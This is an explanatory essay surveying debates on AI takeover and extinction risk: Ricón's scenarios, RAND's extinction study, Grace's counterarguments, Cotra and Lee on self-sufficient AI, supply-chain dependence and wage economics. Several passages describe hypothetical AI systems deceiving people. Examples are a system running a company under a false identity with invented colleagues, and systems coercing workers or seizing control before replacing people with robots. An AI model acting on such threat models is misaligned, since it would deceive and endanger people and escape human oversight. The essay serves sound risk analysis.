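A project that is half thinking finishes only about twice as fast, while one that is 90 per cent thinking finishes about nine times as fast. Breaking into a computer network is nearly all thinking, but building a robot factory is mostly not. Ricón accepts this point in his reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that no amount of thought can replace experiments. He says the system would make its money online first and then pay for the experiments, more slowly and perhaps without anyone noticing.

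Writers also disagree about how much planning can achieve. Some writers on AI risk say we can be confident that a much more intelligent opponent will win without knowing how, just as an amateur knows that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, will win but can't guess its moves. If that is true of the world in general, there is little point in checking whether existing technology is enough, because the system will always find a way. Ricón disagrees in Nintil. A Go program can play millions of games against itself on a perfectly predictable board, but no one can rehearse a civil war that way, and he doubts that any intelligence could reliably start one through a chain of small, odd-looking events. He does expect surprises in software, where a program behaves the same way every time and attackers keep finding flaws that nobody had imagined.

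### One of Ricón's scenarios

In one of the essay's short scenarios, an AI system sets up a company under a false identity and hires a chief of staff it never meets. It poses as a brilliant recluse who has an inheritance and wants to build robots. The chief of staff handles whatever must be done in person, and the company later hires other employees. The system does most of the engineering. It also invents colleagues and writes as them in the company's internal chat, so that the real employees don't wonder how so few people are getting so much done. Once the robots are good enough, they run the factory themselves, and the company opens sites in several countries so that no one sees the whole operation.

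Existing technology is enough for the early stages, since software can already move money and give people work, and many employees rarely meet their boss. Building robots would be harder, and Ricón isn't sure that a system could engineer good ones without trial and error and on-site experts. He also expects that someone would eventually notice a fully automated factory, and that the system would at some point have to defend its sites against governments.

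He concludes that without nanotechnology a system needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots. Since general-purpose robots are still unproven at work, a system relying on existing technology would need human cooperation. His scenario is believable up to the point where the company is rich and has a capable staff, which many human founders have achieved without endangering anyone. Going from there to defeating humanity is a much bigger step, and in his scenario it depends on machines that don't yet exist.

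### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

Writers often turn to analogies when they lack details. The 2023 essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* uses two to argue that a defeat by machines would be boring. Its title contrasts Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, with Stuxnet, a real computer worm discovered in 2010. Stuxnet damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

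According to the essay, humans have killed about 80 per cent of all chimpanzees in roughly a century, even though killing them is illegal. We did it without any remarkable weapon, through hunting, disease and the destruction of their forests, mostly while pursuing other things. The essay argues that the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs also required nothing magical. Gunpowder, steel and resistance to disease were enough for the Spaniards to bring down a delicate political order.

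Ecology offers a way to be more exact about the chimpanzees. In a standard model of two competing species, species A drives out species B if

α × K_A > K_B

and B cannot do the same to A. K_A and K_B are the numbers of each species that the environment could support if the other were absent, and α measures how much one member of A takes from B, compared with what a member of B would use. Intelligence does not appear in the inequality. It helps a species only if it raises the number the species can support or the amount it takes from its rival. Humans managed both with chimpanzees, because farming supported billions of us on land that included their forests.

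For AI systems, α is not zero, since data centres use electricity, land and water that people also want. But the model assumes that the two sides only compete. AI systems still depend on people, so a fall in the human population would also lower K_A. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) extends the ecological comparison by deriving three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. It proposes a way to assess risk but doesn't establish that AI systems will behave like a rival species.

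The conquistadors are a better analogy for the role of access. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His guns mattered, but so did a smallpox epidemic and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, who were already enemies of the Aztecs. This shows that a small force can topple a state if it can recruit that state's enemies and subjects, not that the Spaniards were more intelligent. Karnofsky describes something similar when the AI copies in his scenario recruit human allies. Unlike people developing AI, however, the Aztecs had played no part in creating their opponents and had no chance to inspect them before they landed. The conquest also ended in subjection rather than extinction, and millions of indigenous people lived on under Spanish rule.

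*Stuxnet, not Skynet* goes beyond existing technology and human-level systems. Its AI is vastly superhuman, and before the final attack it spends several years helping people automate the economy and their armies, so that the factories will keep running after the workers die. The author considers this the hard part. One reader objected that keeping everything running after people had gone would be much harder still. Another argued that the story actually supports the case for controlling dangerous machines, since the AI never reaches the final attack if people keep control of the factories, drones and laboratories. Lanier made much the same point about actuators in 2014.

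### Is intelligence enough of an advantage?

In these analogies, the more capable side wins. Katja Grace (2022), who leads AI Impacts, doubts that this pattern holds. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she observes that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats and have not defeated them in any sense. The ecological model suggests this is because an elephant takes almost nothing that a gnat needs, so α is close to zero.

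Her evidence from human society is harder to dismiss. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far from enough to dominate the world. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than the people they govern. Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, is not a major world power. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI system may start with none of them.

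Grace argues that humans differ enough in intelligence for these comparisons to be informative. In chess, for example, the gap between a mediocre player and a champion is large even compared with the gap between a mediocre player and random moves. But her figures compare individuals who live in the same society and use the same tools, so they are weak evidence about a population of fast, tireless AI copies that work together.

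More fundamentally, Grace argues that human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because people have accumulated and shared knowledge over thousands of years and built institutions that let millions of them cooperate. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians. We should therefore not expect a system somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society.

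Grace acknowledges that part of this supports the other side. AI systems can read most of what humanity has written, and they may well coordinate better than people do. Whether they can turn these advantages into power depends on what society lets them do. If they own no property and earn no wages, and their owners keep the profits from their work, they will gain power slowly or not at all. Her objection seriously weakens arguments that start from intelligence alone. It does less damage to an argument that starts from access, because its premises already include the money and positions that Grace says the system would lack. But it also makes that argument depend much more on the premise that the system has such access.

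One of her questions has a mathematical answer. Grace knows of no reason why the more intelligent side should win in the long run if the other side begins with more resources. Ricón quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that in a contest a small advantage can be decisive, since a runner wins by a fraction of a second. The classic problem known as the gambler's ruin shows how far each of them is right. Two players stake one token per round until one of them has everything. If a player wins each round with probability p, starts with a tokens and there are N tokens in all, the chance of taking the lot is

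(1 − s^a) ÷ (1 − s^N), where s = (1 − p) ÷ p.

Suppose one player has a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, the loser of a round gives the winner one token, and there are 200 tokens in total. If that player starts with half the tokens, they will win them all about 98 times in 100, so a small edge nearly decides the game when the players start equal. If they start with 10 tokens against 190, the chance drops to 33 per cent. An advantage in skill can overcome a large disadvantage in resources, but it often won't. The calculation also assumes that the richer player keeps playing by the same rules despite repeated losses. People who saw an AI system steadily gaining on them could change the rules or stop playing.

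Grace also applies the argument for AI risk to corporations. Large companies pursue goals, have abilities far beyond any individual's and don't share all our values, yet few people think they will end humanity. The obvious explanation, and a good one, is that companies consist of humans, who can refuse orders, leave or talk to a journalist. But anyone who relies on this explanation has to show that an AI system would not face the same restraint. The system in Ricón's company scenario would face that restraint, because it relies on unsuspecting employees.

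### RAND's extinction study

Most of this debate proceeds without numbers about harm. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, tried to supply some in a report of May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RR-A3034-1). Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the work, gives his own account in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

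Forecasters had often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. Vermeer and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that such figures were much use to governments, so they tried to work out how AI could cause extinction. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They did not count a collapse of society as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

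A RAND report examined nuclear war, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet, and judged nuclear war the least likely of the three to cause human extinction. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI system could launch them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The report identified no plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction, according to The Sociable's news article *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes it at length.

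Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than 4,000 alive, a disease could spare no more than one person in two million. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI system would have to reach those as well. Vermeer calls this a plausible extinction threat. The report says more cautiously that the researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

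According to the team, ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. Some industrial gases, however, trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. Anyone making that much would have to evade international monitoring. The team calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", The Sociable reports, but finds it unclear what AI would contribute.

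From the three cases the team drew up four capabilities that an AI system would need:

- It would have to adopt extinction as its objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep its actions hidden for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating when there were no longer people to maintain it.

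The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four capabilities. They also found that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be extremely difficult to carry out. Yet Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and he doesn't consider the idea of extinction by AI absurd. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution because people highly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather see fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety, all of which would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever became hostile.

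The study is the most careful work available on whether existing technology could kill everyone, but its hypothesis favoured the sceptics, because only a scenario that conclusively works could refute it. Failing to find such a scenario in the three cases it examined would not have shown that none exists, and the third case may be one. The study also notes that an adversary might combine several methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster. Assessing each method separately may therefore understate their combined danger.

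The fourth capability, operating without human maintainers, is the biggest problem for the argument about access. The warheads and the chemical industry already exist, but machinery that could maintain itself as everyone who runs it dies does not. RAND's findings therefore suggest that a system limited to existing technology could do terrible damage but would probably destroy itself before it killed everyone.

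### Control before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on such risks, replied that RAND had set the wrong threshold, because an AI system could take control without killing everyone. People who seize power by force seldom kill everyone they want to rule. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about one in 8,000, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI system had control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to.

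The Observatory also objects that a hostile system would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. This is fair, but it isn't evidence that a fourth method exists. The point about control is much stronger, because outcompeting people doesn't require killing them. An AI system could still have succeeded if 800,000 people survived a pandemic, or if eight billion survived a successful coup.

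Rotterdam is a weaker example than it first appears. The Dutch had been fighting a much larger army for four days and had already lost most of the country, so the bombing was only the last of several reasons to surrender. Germany also had soldiers to occupy the country. To get the same result, an AI system would need people who obeyed it or machines that could do a soldier's work. The occupation ended after five years because foreign armies drove the Germans out. If humans lost control worldwide, there might be nobody outside to do that, but the AI system would first have had to win everywhere, including in places where it had little access.

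Taking control first would make the requirement that RAND found hardest easier to meet. A system in charge of a functioning economy could keep people working in the power stations and mines while it built machines to replace them. Until then, though, it would depend on workers who could find out what the machines were for and stop working.

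## Could AI systems keep running without people?

AI systems depend on people to make their chips, cool the buildings that house them, and generate their electricity. RAND concluded that a system could not cause human extinction unless it could keep operating without people to maintain it. The same problem would arise well short of extinction, because power stations would also go without maintenance if their workers went into hiding or on strike.

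### The objection

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that nobody can control the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI system would start with none of these. He wrote that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A system that killed or drove away the people who do this work would soon shut down.

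AI Impacts adds that a system could not be sure it was able to do this work until it had tried. Robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, since most people have such hands and still can't make a computer chip. The system would have to practise first or risk its future on untested skills. People would notice an AI system making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

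This argument assumes that the system has long-term goals and needs to survive to pursue them. A system without such goals might not mind destroying itself, but AI Impacts thinks it would also have less reason to seize power. Murder-suicide is still possible, as it is among humans. One reader replied that any AI system would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question was how long. How long it would need them depends on the supply chain.

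### The supply chain, step by step

Suppose that all human work stopped tomorrow, but AI software could still operate every machine that takes instructions. Let R_i be the reserve of some necessary item i, such as diesel or working chips, and U_i the rate at which the system uses it up. The system can then run for

T = the smallest value of R_i ÷ U_i.

If the grid failed, a data centre with two days of diesel would run for only two days, even if it had enough chips for six years. Each time in the table is a rough estimate for the case where only that row's kind of work stops.

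| Step | How automated it is | Skill that is hard to replace | How long AI would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Control mostly automatic; repairs manual | Finding faults, restarting a dead grid | Days to weeks |
| Cooling | Control automatic; upkeep manual | Fixing leaks and pumps, treating water | Weeks to months |
| Server replacement | Software detects faults; people swap parts | Diagnosing odd failures | Years, with fewer and fewer chips |
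| Networks | Rerouting automatic; cable repair manual | Splicing fibre, often at sea | Years within one site; months to years between sites |
| Chip fabrication | Routine handling automatic; tuning and repair manual | Knowing each machine's quirks | Five years or more |
| Mining | Some trucks and trains driverless | Blasting, repairs, judging rock | Weeks for coal; years for chip materials |
| Transport | Some vehicles driverless; loading mostly manual | Handling mixed loads, roadside repairs | Days to weeks where fuel arrives by road |
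| Robot manufacture | Some assembly automatic | Final assembly, fixing production lines | Years for factory robots; less for fragile ones |

Electricity would run out first. An AI system could make grid operators' decisions, such as cutting off customers in Texas in February 2021 when the whole grid was less than five minutes from collapse, but it could not do the physical work. Gas-fired stations produce about 40 per cent of US electricity and keep little fuel on site, so they depend on pipelines that people maintain. Coal stations usually have enough fuel for some weeks. Nuclear reactors can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but they shut down automatically when something goes wrong, and people have to find the fault before restarting them. After a blackout, a typical data centre has enough diesel to run its backup generators for one to three days.

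Robots already do some of the work on power lines, but in these examples they assist crews rather than replace them. Hydro-Québec's *Inspection and maintenance innovations for power transmission systems* describes LineROVer, a compact machine that the Canadian utility first developed to remove ice and now also uses for inspection and maintenance. *Robots Are Coming*, an article in the trade publication T&D World, says that robots that hang from the line serve as a line worker's extended eyes and arms, and can make temporary repairs. In an example that is now seven years old, the EPRI Journal (2019) described a robot that climbed an insulator and tested it, after which a person removed the tool and read the results.

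A complete cooling failure leaves the least time to respond. A modern rack of AI chips can draw 120 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, and weighs about 1.4 tonnes. If warming a kilogram of it by one degree takes about 0.5 kilojoules, the rack heats up by roughly 10 degrees a minute without cooling, so it has to switch itself off within minutes. Well-designed equipment can still run for a long time without maintenance. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of servers off the Orkney Islands. Only 6 of its 855 servers failed in about two years, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land. However, the container was powered through a cable from the shore.

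AI chips fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them caused by failures of the chips or their memory. If each of these failures had permanently disabled one chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would be lost each year. At that rate, a system that started with a million chips and never replaced any would have about 620,000 after five years and 390,000 after ten. AI Impacts puts a chip's working life at five to seven years, so the decline might become much steeper as the chips near that age.

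The world's roughly 600 undersea cables have 150 to 200 faults a year, which specialised ships repair. Fishing and anchors cause about three quarters of these faults, so if ships stopped sailing, each cable would run for 12 to 16 years on average before a fault, provided that the stations at either end still had power.

If chip-making stopped, existing chips would keep running for years, but chip-making would be the hardest step to restart. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps over about three months. About 90 per cent of chips survive if each step spoils one in 10,000, but only 37 per cent survive if each step spoils one in 1,000. Engineers keep losses low partly through knowledge they learned on the job and never wrote down. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns, and it relies on thousands of suppliers.

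Mining and robot manufacture are already partly automated. Staff in Perth supervise driverless trucks at iron mines about 1,500 kilometres away, and the Japanese company Fanuc has a plant where robots build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. But mechanics still visit the mines, and Fanuc's plant needs parts from elsewhere. Making everything locally is far more difficult. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised a proposal to build a robotic industry on the Moon over a few decades and six generations of machinery, of which only the last would make all its own electronics.

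### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, which corresponds closely to this problem. She defines it as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and supporting industry, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra, whose earlier estimates Karnofsky used to count AI copies, now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

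At first, such an AI population could grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. After that, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra expects that over longer periods it would also have to find new sources of energy and materials, cope with pollution from its own industry, and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

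Her definition requires growth, but even a population that stayed the same size would need nearly the whole supply chain. If chips last six years, a population that runs on a million of them has to make about 167,000 a year. Robots that could run the power stations but not make chips would increase T without making the system self-sufficient.

To meet the definition, AI systems must already have the machines they need in place, as well as the ability to use them. An AI system might be able to maintain a power station through robots, but if the station still relied on human mechanics, the robots would not be there when the people died. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage of her definition, because she expects companies to automate their production as soon as AI systems can handle it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than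 a couple of years, and says AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that lagged behind. This is plausible for software and chip design, but less so for mines and electricity grids, which are heavily regulated and replace their equipment slowly.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. She described one route in an October 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She expects that in the early 2030s, AI systems will be better than the best human experts at any job people can do remotely on a computer. They could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two might be able to make more of themselves without people. Those systems would be superhuman, so her forecast offers little support for the claim that a system at the level of skilled people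 could use today's machines to keep running without people.

Later, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three further milestones, which she calls adequacy, parity and supremacy. Let Y(H, A) be the output of an industry that uses both humans and AI systems, Y(0, A) its output without the humans, and Y(H, 0) its output without the AI systems. Her milestones are the first times at which

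- adequacy: Y(0, A) > 0
- parity: Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0)
- supremacy: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A).

Farming has not reached adequacy, because its machines would produce nothing without farmers, even though removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90 per cent. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner no longer helps a computer to win.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from power stations to chip factories. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. Parity might follow about two years later, and supremacy within another year. Production would reach the milestones later, once AI systems were widespread enough and had enough robots to operate. Adequacy in production would still fall a little short of self-sufficiency, because machines that made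 one chip for every two that failed would still be producing chips but would eventually run out. Cotra thinks that by the time production reached supremacy, every country would depend on an automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, interviewed Cotra and Lee together in 2026 for *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra again said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median forecast was 50 years. He gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

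Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee comes from what they think is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra believes the main problem is the software, as it was with self-driving cars, and she expects the training methods that improved chatbots to improve robots too. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. He pointed to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunches around a university campus. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and the company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't in use everywhere.

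Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes quite predictable once such a trend begins, but said repairs might still make the robots uneconomic. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

The arithmetic supports Cotra more than one might expect. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoids in the first year and doubled their output annually, the total would reach 100 million in a little over 13 years. Starting from the 90,000 deliveries that Bank of America forecasts for 2026, it would take about ten. But these totals include robots that no longer work. By then output would be about 50 million a year, and if each robot lasted only a week, about one million would be working at any time. Repairability therefore matters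 at least as much as the growth rate. It is also unclear whether this growth has started, since humanoids are still unproven at work.

To illustrate the importance of tacit knowledge, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra and Lee disagreed about how far AI systems would face the same problem. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on tacit knowledge because it would be profitable. She also thinks more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her answer works best if the training happens while the experts are still there. After the experts had gone, AI systems learning by trial and error would have to succeed before the existing chips wore out.

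They also disagreed about incentives. Cotra and Collier argued that demand for AI chips gives companies a strong reason to automate chip factories, especially because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can't expand fast enough. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable but wasn't sure that automation would help much, because the industry may be short of experts rather than routine workers. Collier then asked about the thousands of less profitable components further up the supply chain. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would do those jobs too, much as one language model can write both essays and computer code.

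Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. Those people have to be in the right places, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. This is the strongest part of his case, because a company that has saved 99 per cent of its labour costs may have little reason to spend heavily on automating the rest. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She thought a few thousand might eventually be enough, with millions of robots doing most of the work, while Lee expected the number to stay far higher.

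Cotra and Lee both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next couple of years. She wants to track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids and the share of AI production that machines carry out. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoids rose quickly, even if their hands were poor, because factories could fit bigger knobs to their equipment. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Industry still buys far more specialised robots than humanoids, which fits Lee's view, but sales would look much the same at the start of the growth Cotra expects.

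Cotra can also imagine a route that doesn't rely on ordinary robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee didn't rule this out but thought it might take decades. Either way, it depends on technology that hasn't been invented.

### Paying, deceiving or coercing people

An AI system that had taken over a power company could keep the power stations running by continuing to pay the staff. It would need to deceive them very little, because their work would be the same as before and few of them know whose servers use the electricity. This would work only while the staff could still buy food and housing with their wages, so the system would have to keep the economy working and most of the people in it alive.

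Hiring people to build an army of robots would be harder. Replying to readers of Understanding AI, Lee imagined a system with a trillion dollars and the labour of a million workers. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Employees would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. A deserted island would need a port and an airport before construction could start. Hidden workshops could make small arms but not heavy weapons. Lee admitted that a superintelligent system might think of something he couldn't.

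In another discussion on Understanding AI, a reply to a reader makes the similar point that tacit knowledge is scattered among many employees, and that a company would become suspicious if a stranger began asking them oddly specific questions. Both arguments are convincing when the project looks strange, but much weaker when a well-known company openly builds robots for its customers or an employer asks its own engineers to train their automated replacements.

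Coercion gets easier as the number of necessary workers falls. AI Impacts notes that a system would have to win over people with the relevant skills all over the world, which is much harder than persuading a few it has chosen. If 1 per cent of workers refuse, a system that needs ten million has 100,000 opponents in important jobs, while one that needs a thousand has ten. Cotra told Lee that once the number needed is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern.

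As long as the system needs millions of workers, this reply supports the claim that it could permanently disempower people, provided they never regain control. If it needed only a few thousand, it could also let the rest of civilization collapse. It still could not kill everyone without losing its maintenance staff.

### Taking control first

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Lee agreed that an AI system could in theory run a whole society by giving orders through earpieces to people wearing cameras. He thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, though he hoped nobody would put up with it.

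People who do essential work don't always have much power. Governments have for centuries ruled the farmers who fed them, partly because farmers found it hard to organise and needed the harvest themselves. Electricians who shut down a grid would likewise cut off their own families' electricity. But technicians could switch off a data centre without blacking out the nearest town. An AI system would therefore need some way to stop them at every data centre it depended on, until robots could replace them.

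The disagreement over dates matters a great deal. If, for illustration, the system had a 5 per cent chance of losing control each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control for 10 years but only an 8 per cent chance of keeping it for 50. On these assumptions, a system that had to keep control until Lee's median date would probably fail, while one that had to keep it until Cotra's might well succeed. In either case, disempowerment would come first, and human extinction would become possible only once the system could run without people.

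### Living off stockpiles

Stockpiles increase R_i, but they help only if the system stockpiles every item that would run out early. Ten years of spare chips don't help a data centre that has only two days of diesel. Reducing U_i, the rate of use, may be more effective. A server with eight top-end chips draws about 10 kilowatts. On average, 125 ordinary solar panels could supply that, with batteries for the night. If each chip can run 3 to 30 copies of a model and there is enough memory, the server could run 24 to 240 copies.

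A small group of copies could therefore survive the loss of the grid. They would also have far more spare parts than they needed, in abandoned data centres and on rooftops. If the world lost 9 per cent of its remaining AI chips each year, 1 per cent of today's number would be left after about 49 years, though ageing would shorten that time. The system could use the time to build a simpler chip industry, with slow machines that human companies reject because they cost too much per chip.

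All this would require robots that could clean the panels, salvage parts and repair one another. If a robot worked for a week between breakdowns and spent two days on each repair, it could fix three others before it broke down, so the group could keep going as long as the spare parts lasted. But copies built from scrap might be less reliable than the originals, in which case each generation would be worse at making the next. The system would also have to defend its panels and servers against any human survivors.

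*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* sets a much higher requirement. It argues that the robotic infrastructure would have to grow about as large as the whole world economy, with data centres that could survive retaliation, and that this could be difficult to hide. An attacker that planned to rebuild slowly from salvage might manage with less. A system with a stockpile could in principle kill everyone and keep running, because it would not have to keep any workers alive, but only if it already had robots that could do the workers' repair jobs when the attack began.

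## Could AI systems outcompete people through markets?

An AI system could also try to take resources from people through trade, the economic displacement that Krueger described. To succeed, it would have to earn enough to outbid people, and people would have to be unable or unwilling to change the rules.

### Gaining resources lawfully

No major legal system lets software own property, so whatever an AI system earns belongs to a person or a company. The system would therefore need a company whose human directors let it make the decisions, and many directors would do so if it made them rich.

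An AI system could start by selling its work. Suppose one copy costs $0.50 an hour to run and does bookkeeping that customers buy for $2 an hour. The $1.50 profit would pay to run three more copies for an hour, so the business could grow very quickly as long as it could find customers and computers to rent. But rivals can rent computers too, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when the results of a task are easy to measure, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of computing. If the price of bookkeeping fell to $0.50 an hour, the system would have no profit to reinvest. To keep accumulating wealth, it would need something its rivals couldn't copy, such as a better model or its own supply of chips.

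An AI system with money could hire people and bid for land and energy. Suppose a server runs 50 copies of the system, draws 10 kilowatts, and uses chips that rent for $24 an hour. If each copy's work sells for $1 an hour, the server earns $50 an hour. After paying for the chips, its operator could offer up to $26 for the 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity the server uses each hour. That is $2.60 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 15 times what American households pay.

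Finally, the company could try to influence the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that businesses already do this. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to doubt that people would end up with nothing to sell. David Ricardo used it in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Under this principle, producers gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least other work, so even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

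In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applied this to AI with an example about a doctor. The table shows the value an AI system produces with one unit of computing power and the value a person produces in an hour. The person's $50 is invented, since Smith says only that the doctor's other work would be worth much less.

| | Seeing a patient | Electrical engineering |
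|---|---|---|
| AI system | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Person | $200 | $50 |

The AI system is five times better than the person with patients. But together they produce $1,050 if the AI system sees the patient and the person does the engineering, and $2,200 if they swap. So the person keeps the job of seeing patients, because the computing power is worth more in engineering.

Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this. As AI makes society richer, people want more of what AI produces, so using it for a less valuable task always means giving something up. In a very rich society, customers might pay a human doctor $2,000 for an appointment. Smith thinks this outcome is possible, perhaps likely.

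In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) replies that the principle doesn't predict how much people will earn. It shows that both sides gain from trading, which can be true even if a person earns only enough for half a meal. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can replace human workers in every task.

### The wage ceiling

A simple calculation shows how low the wage could go. Suppose anyone can get more AI labour at a cost of c per hour, and that a person produces a fraction h of what an AI copy produces in the same time. A job that takes the copy one hour takes the person 1/h hours. No employer will pay the person more for the whole job than the copy would cost, so

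wage ≤ c × h.

If c is $0.50 and h is 0.2, the person needs five hours to do what AI does for 50 cents, so they can earn at most ten cents an hour. Even if the AI system is only as good as a skilled person, h is 1 and the ceiling is 50 cents an hour, far below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

In Smith's example, the doctor also has an h of 0.2, but a unit of computing power is worth $2,000, so the ceiling is $400 and the doctor can still earn $200. Smith and Barnett could therefore agree on comparative advantage and still disagree about wages. They differ over c, which depends on whether AI labour stays scarce and therefore expensive, or suppliers keep adding more until its price falls to the cost of running it.

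*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a more general ceiling on wages. If A is the value of the output from one unit of computing power, and a worker's most demanding task takes CEU units to replicate, then the worker's wage can't stay above A × CEU. The paper also explains why people and AI systems would not simply divide the work. If only people did some essential task, such as maintaining power stations, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew. This would hold back the whole economy, and the price of the task would rise until somebody automated it. People might keep doing less essential work, such as hospitality, but their wages would stay under the ceiling, because above it automating that work would be profitable too.

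The same model limits the share of national income that goes to workers. Let S be the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work and Q the computing power that exists. Then

labour's share ≤ S ÷ (Q + S).

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, which would make S at least 8 × 10^25 for eight billion people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22. With those figures, the limit on labour's share is above 99.9 per cent, so it has no effect. But current AI models may need only 10^13 operations per second per copy. If that were enough to replicate a person's work, the limit would be 89 per cent today, and a hundredfold increase in computing power would cut it to 7 per cent.

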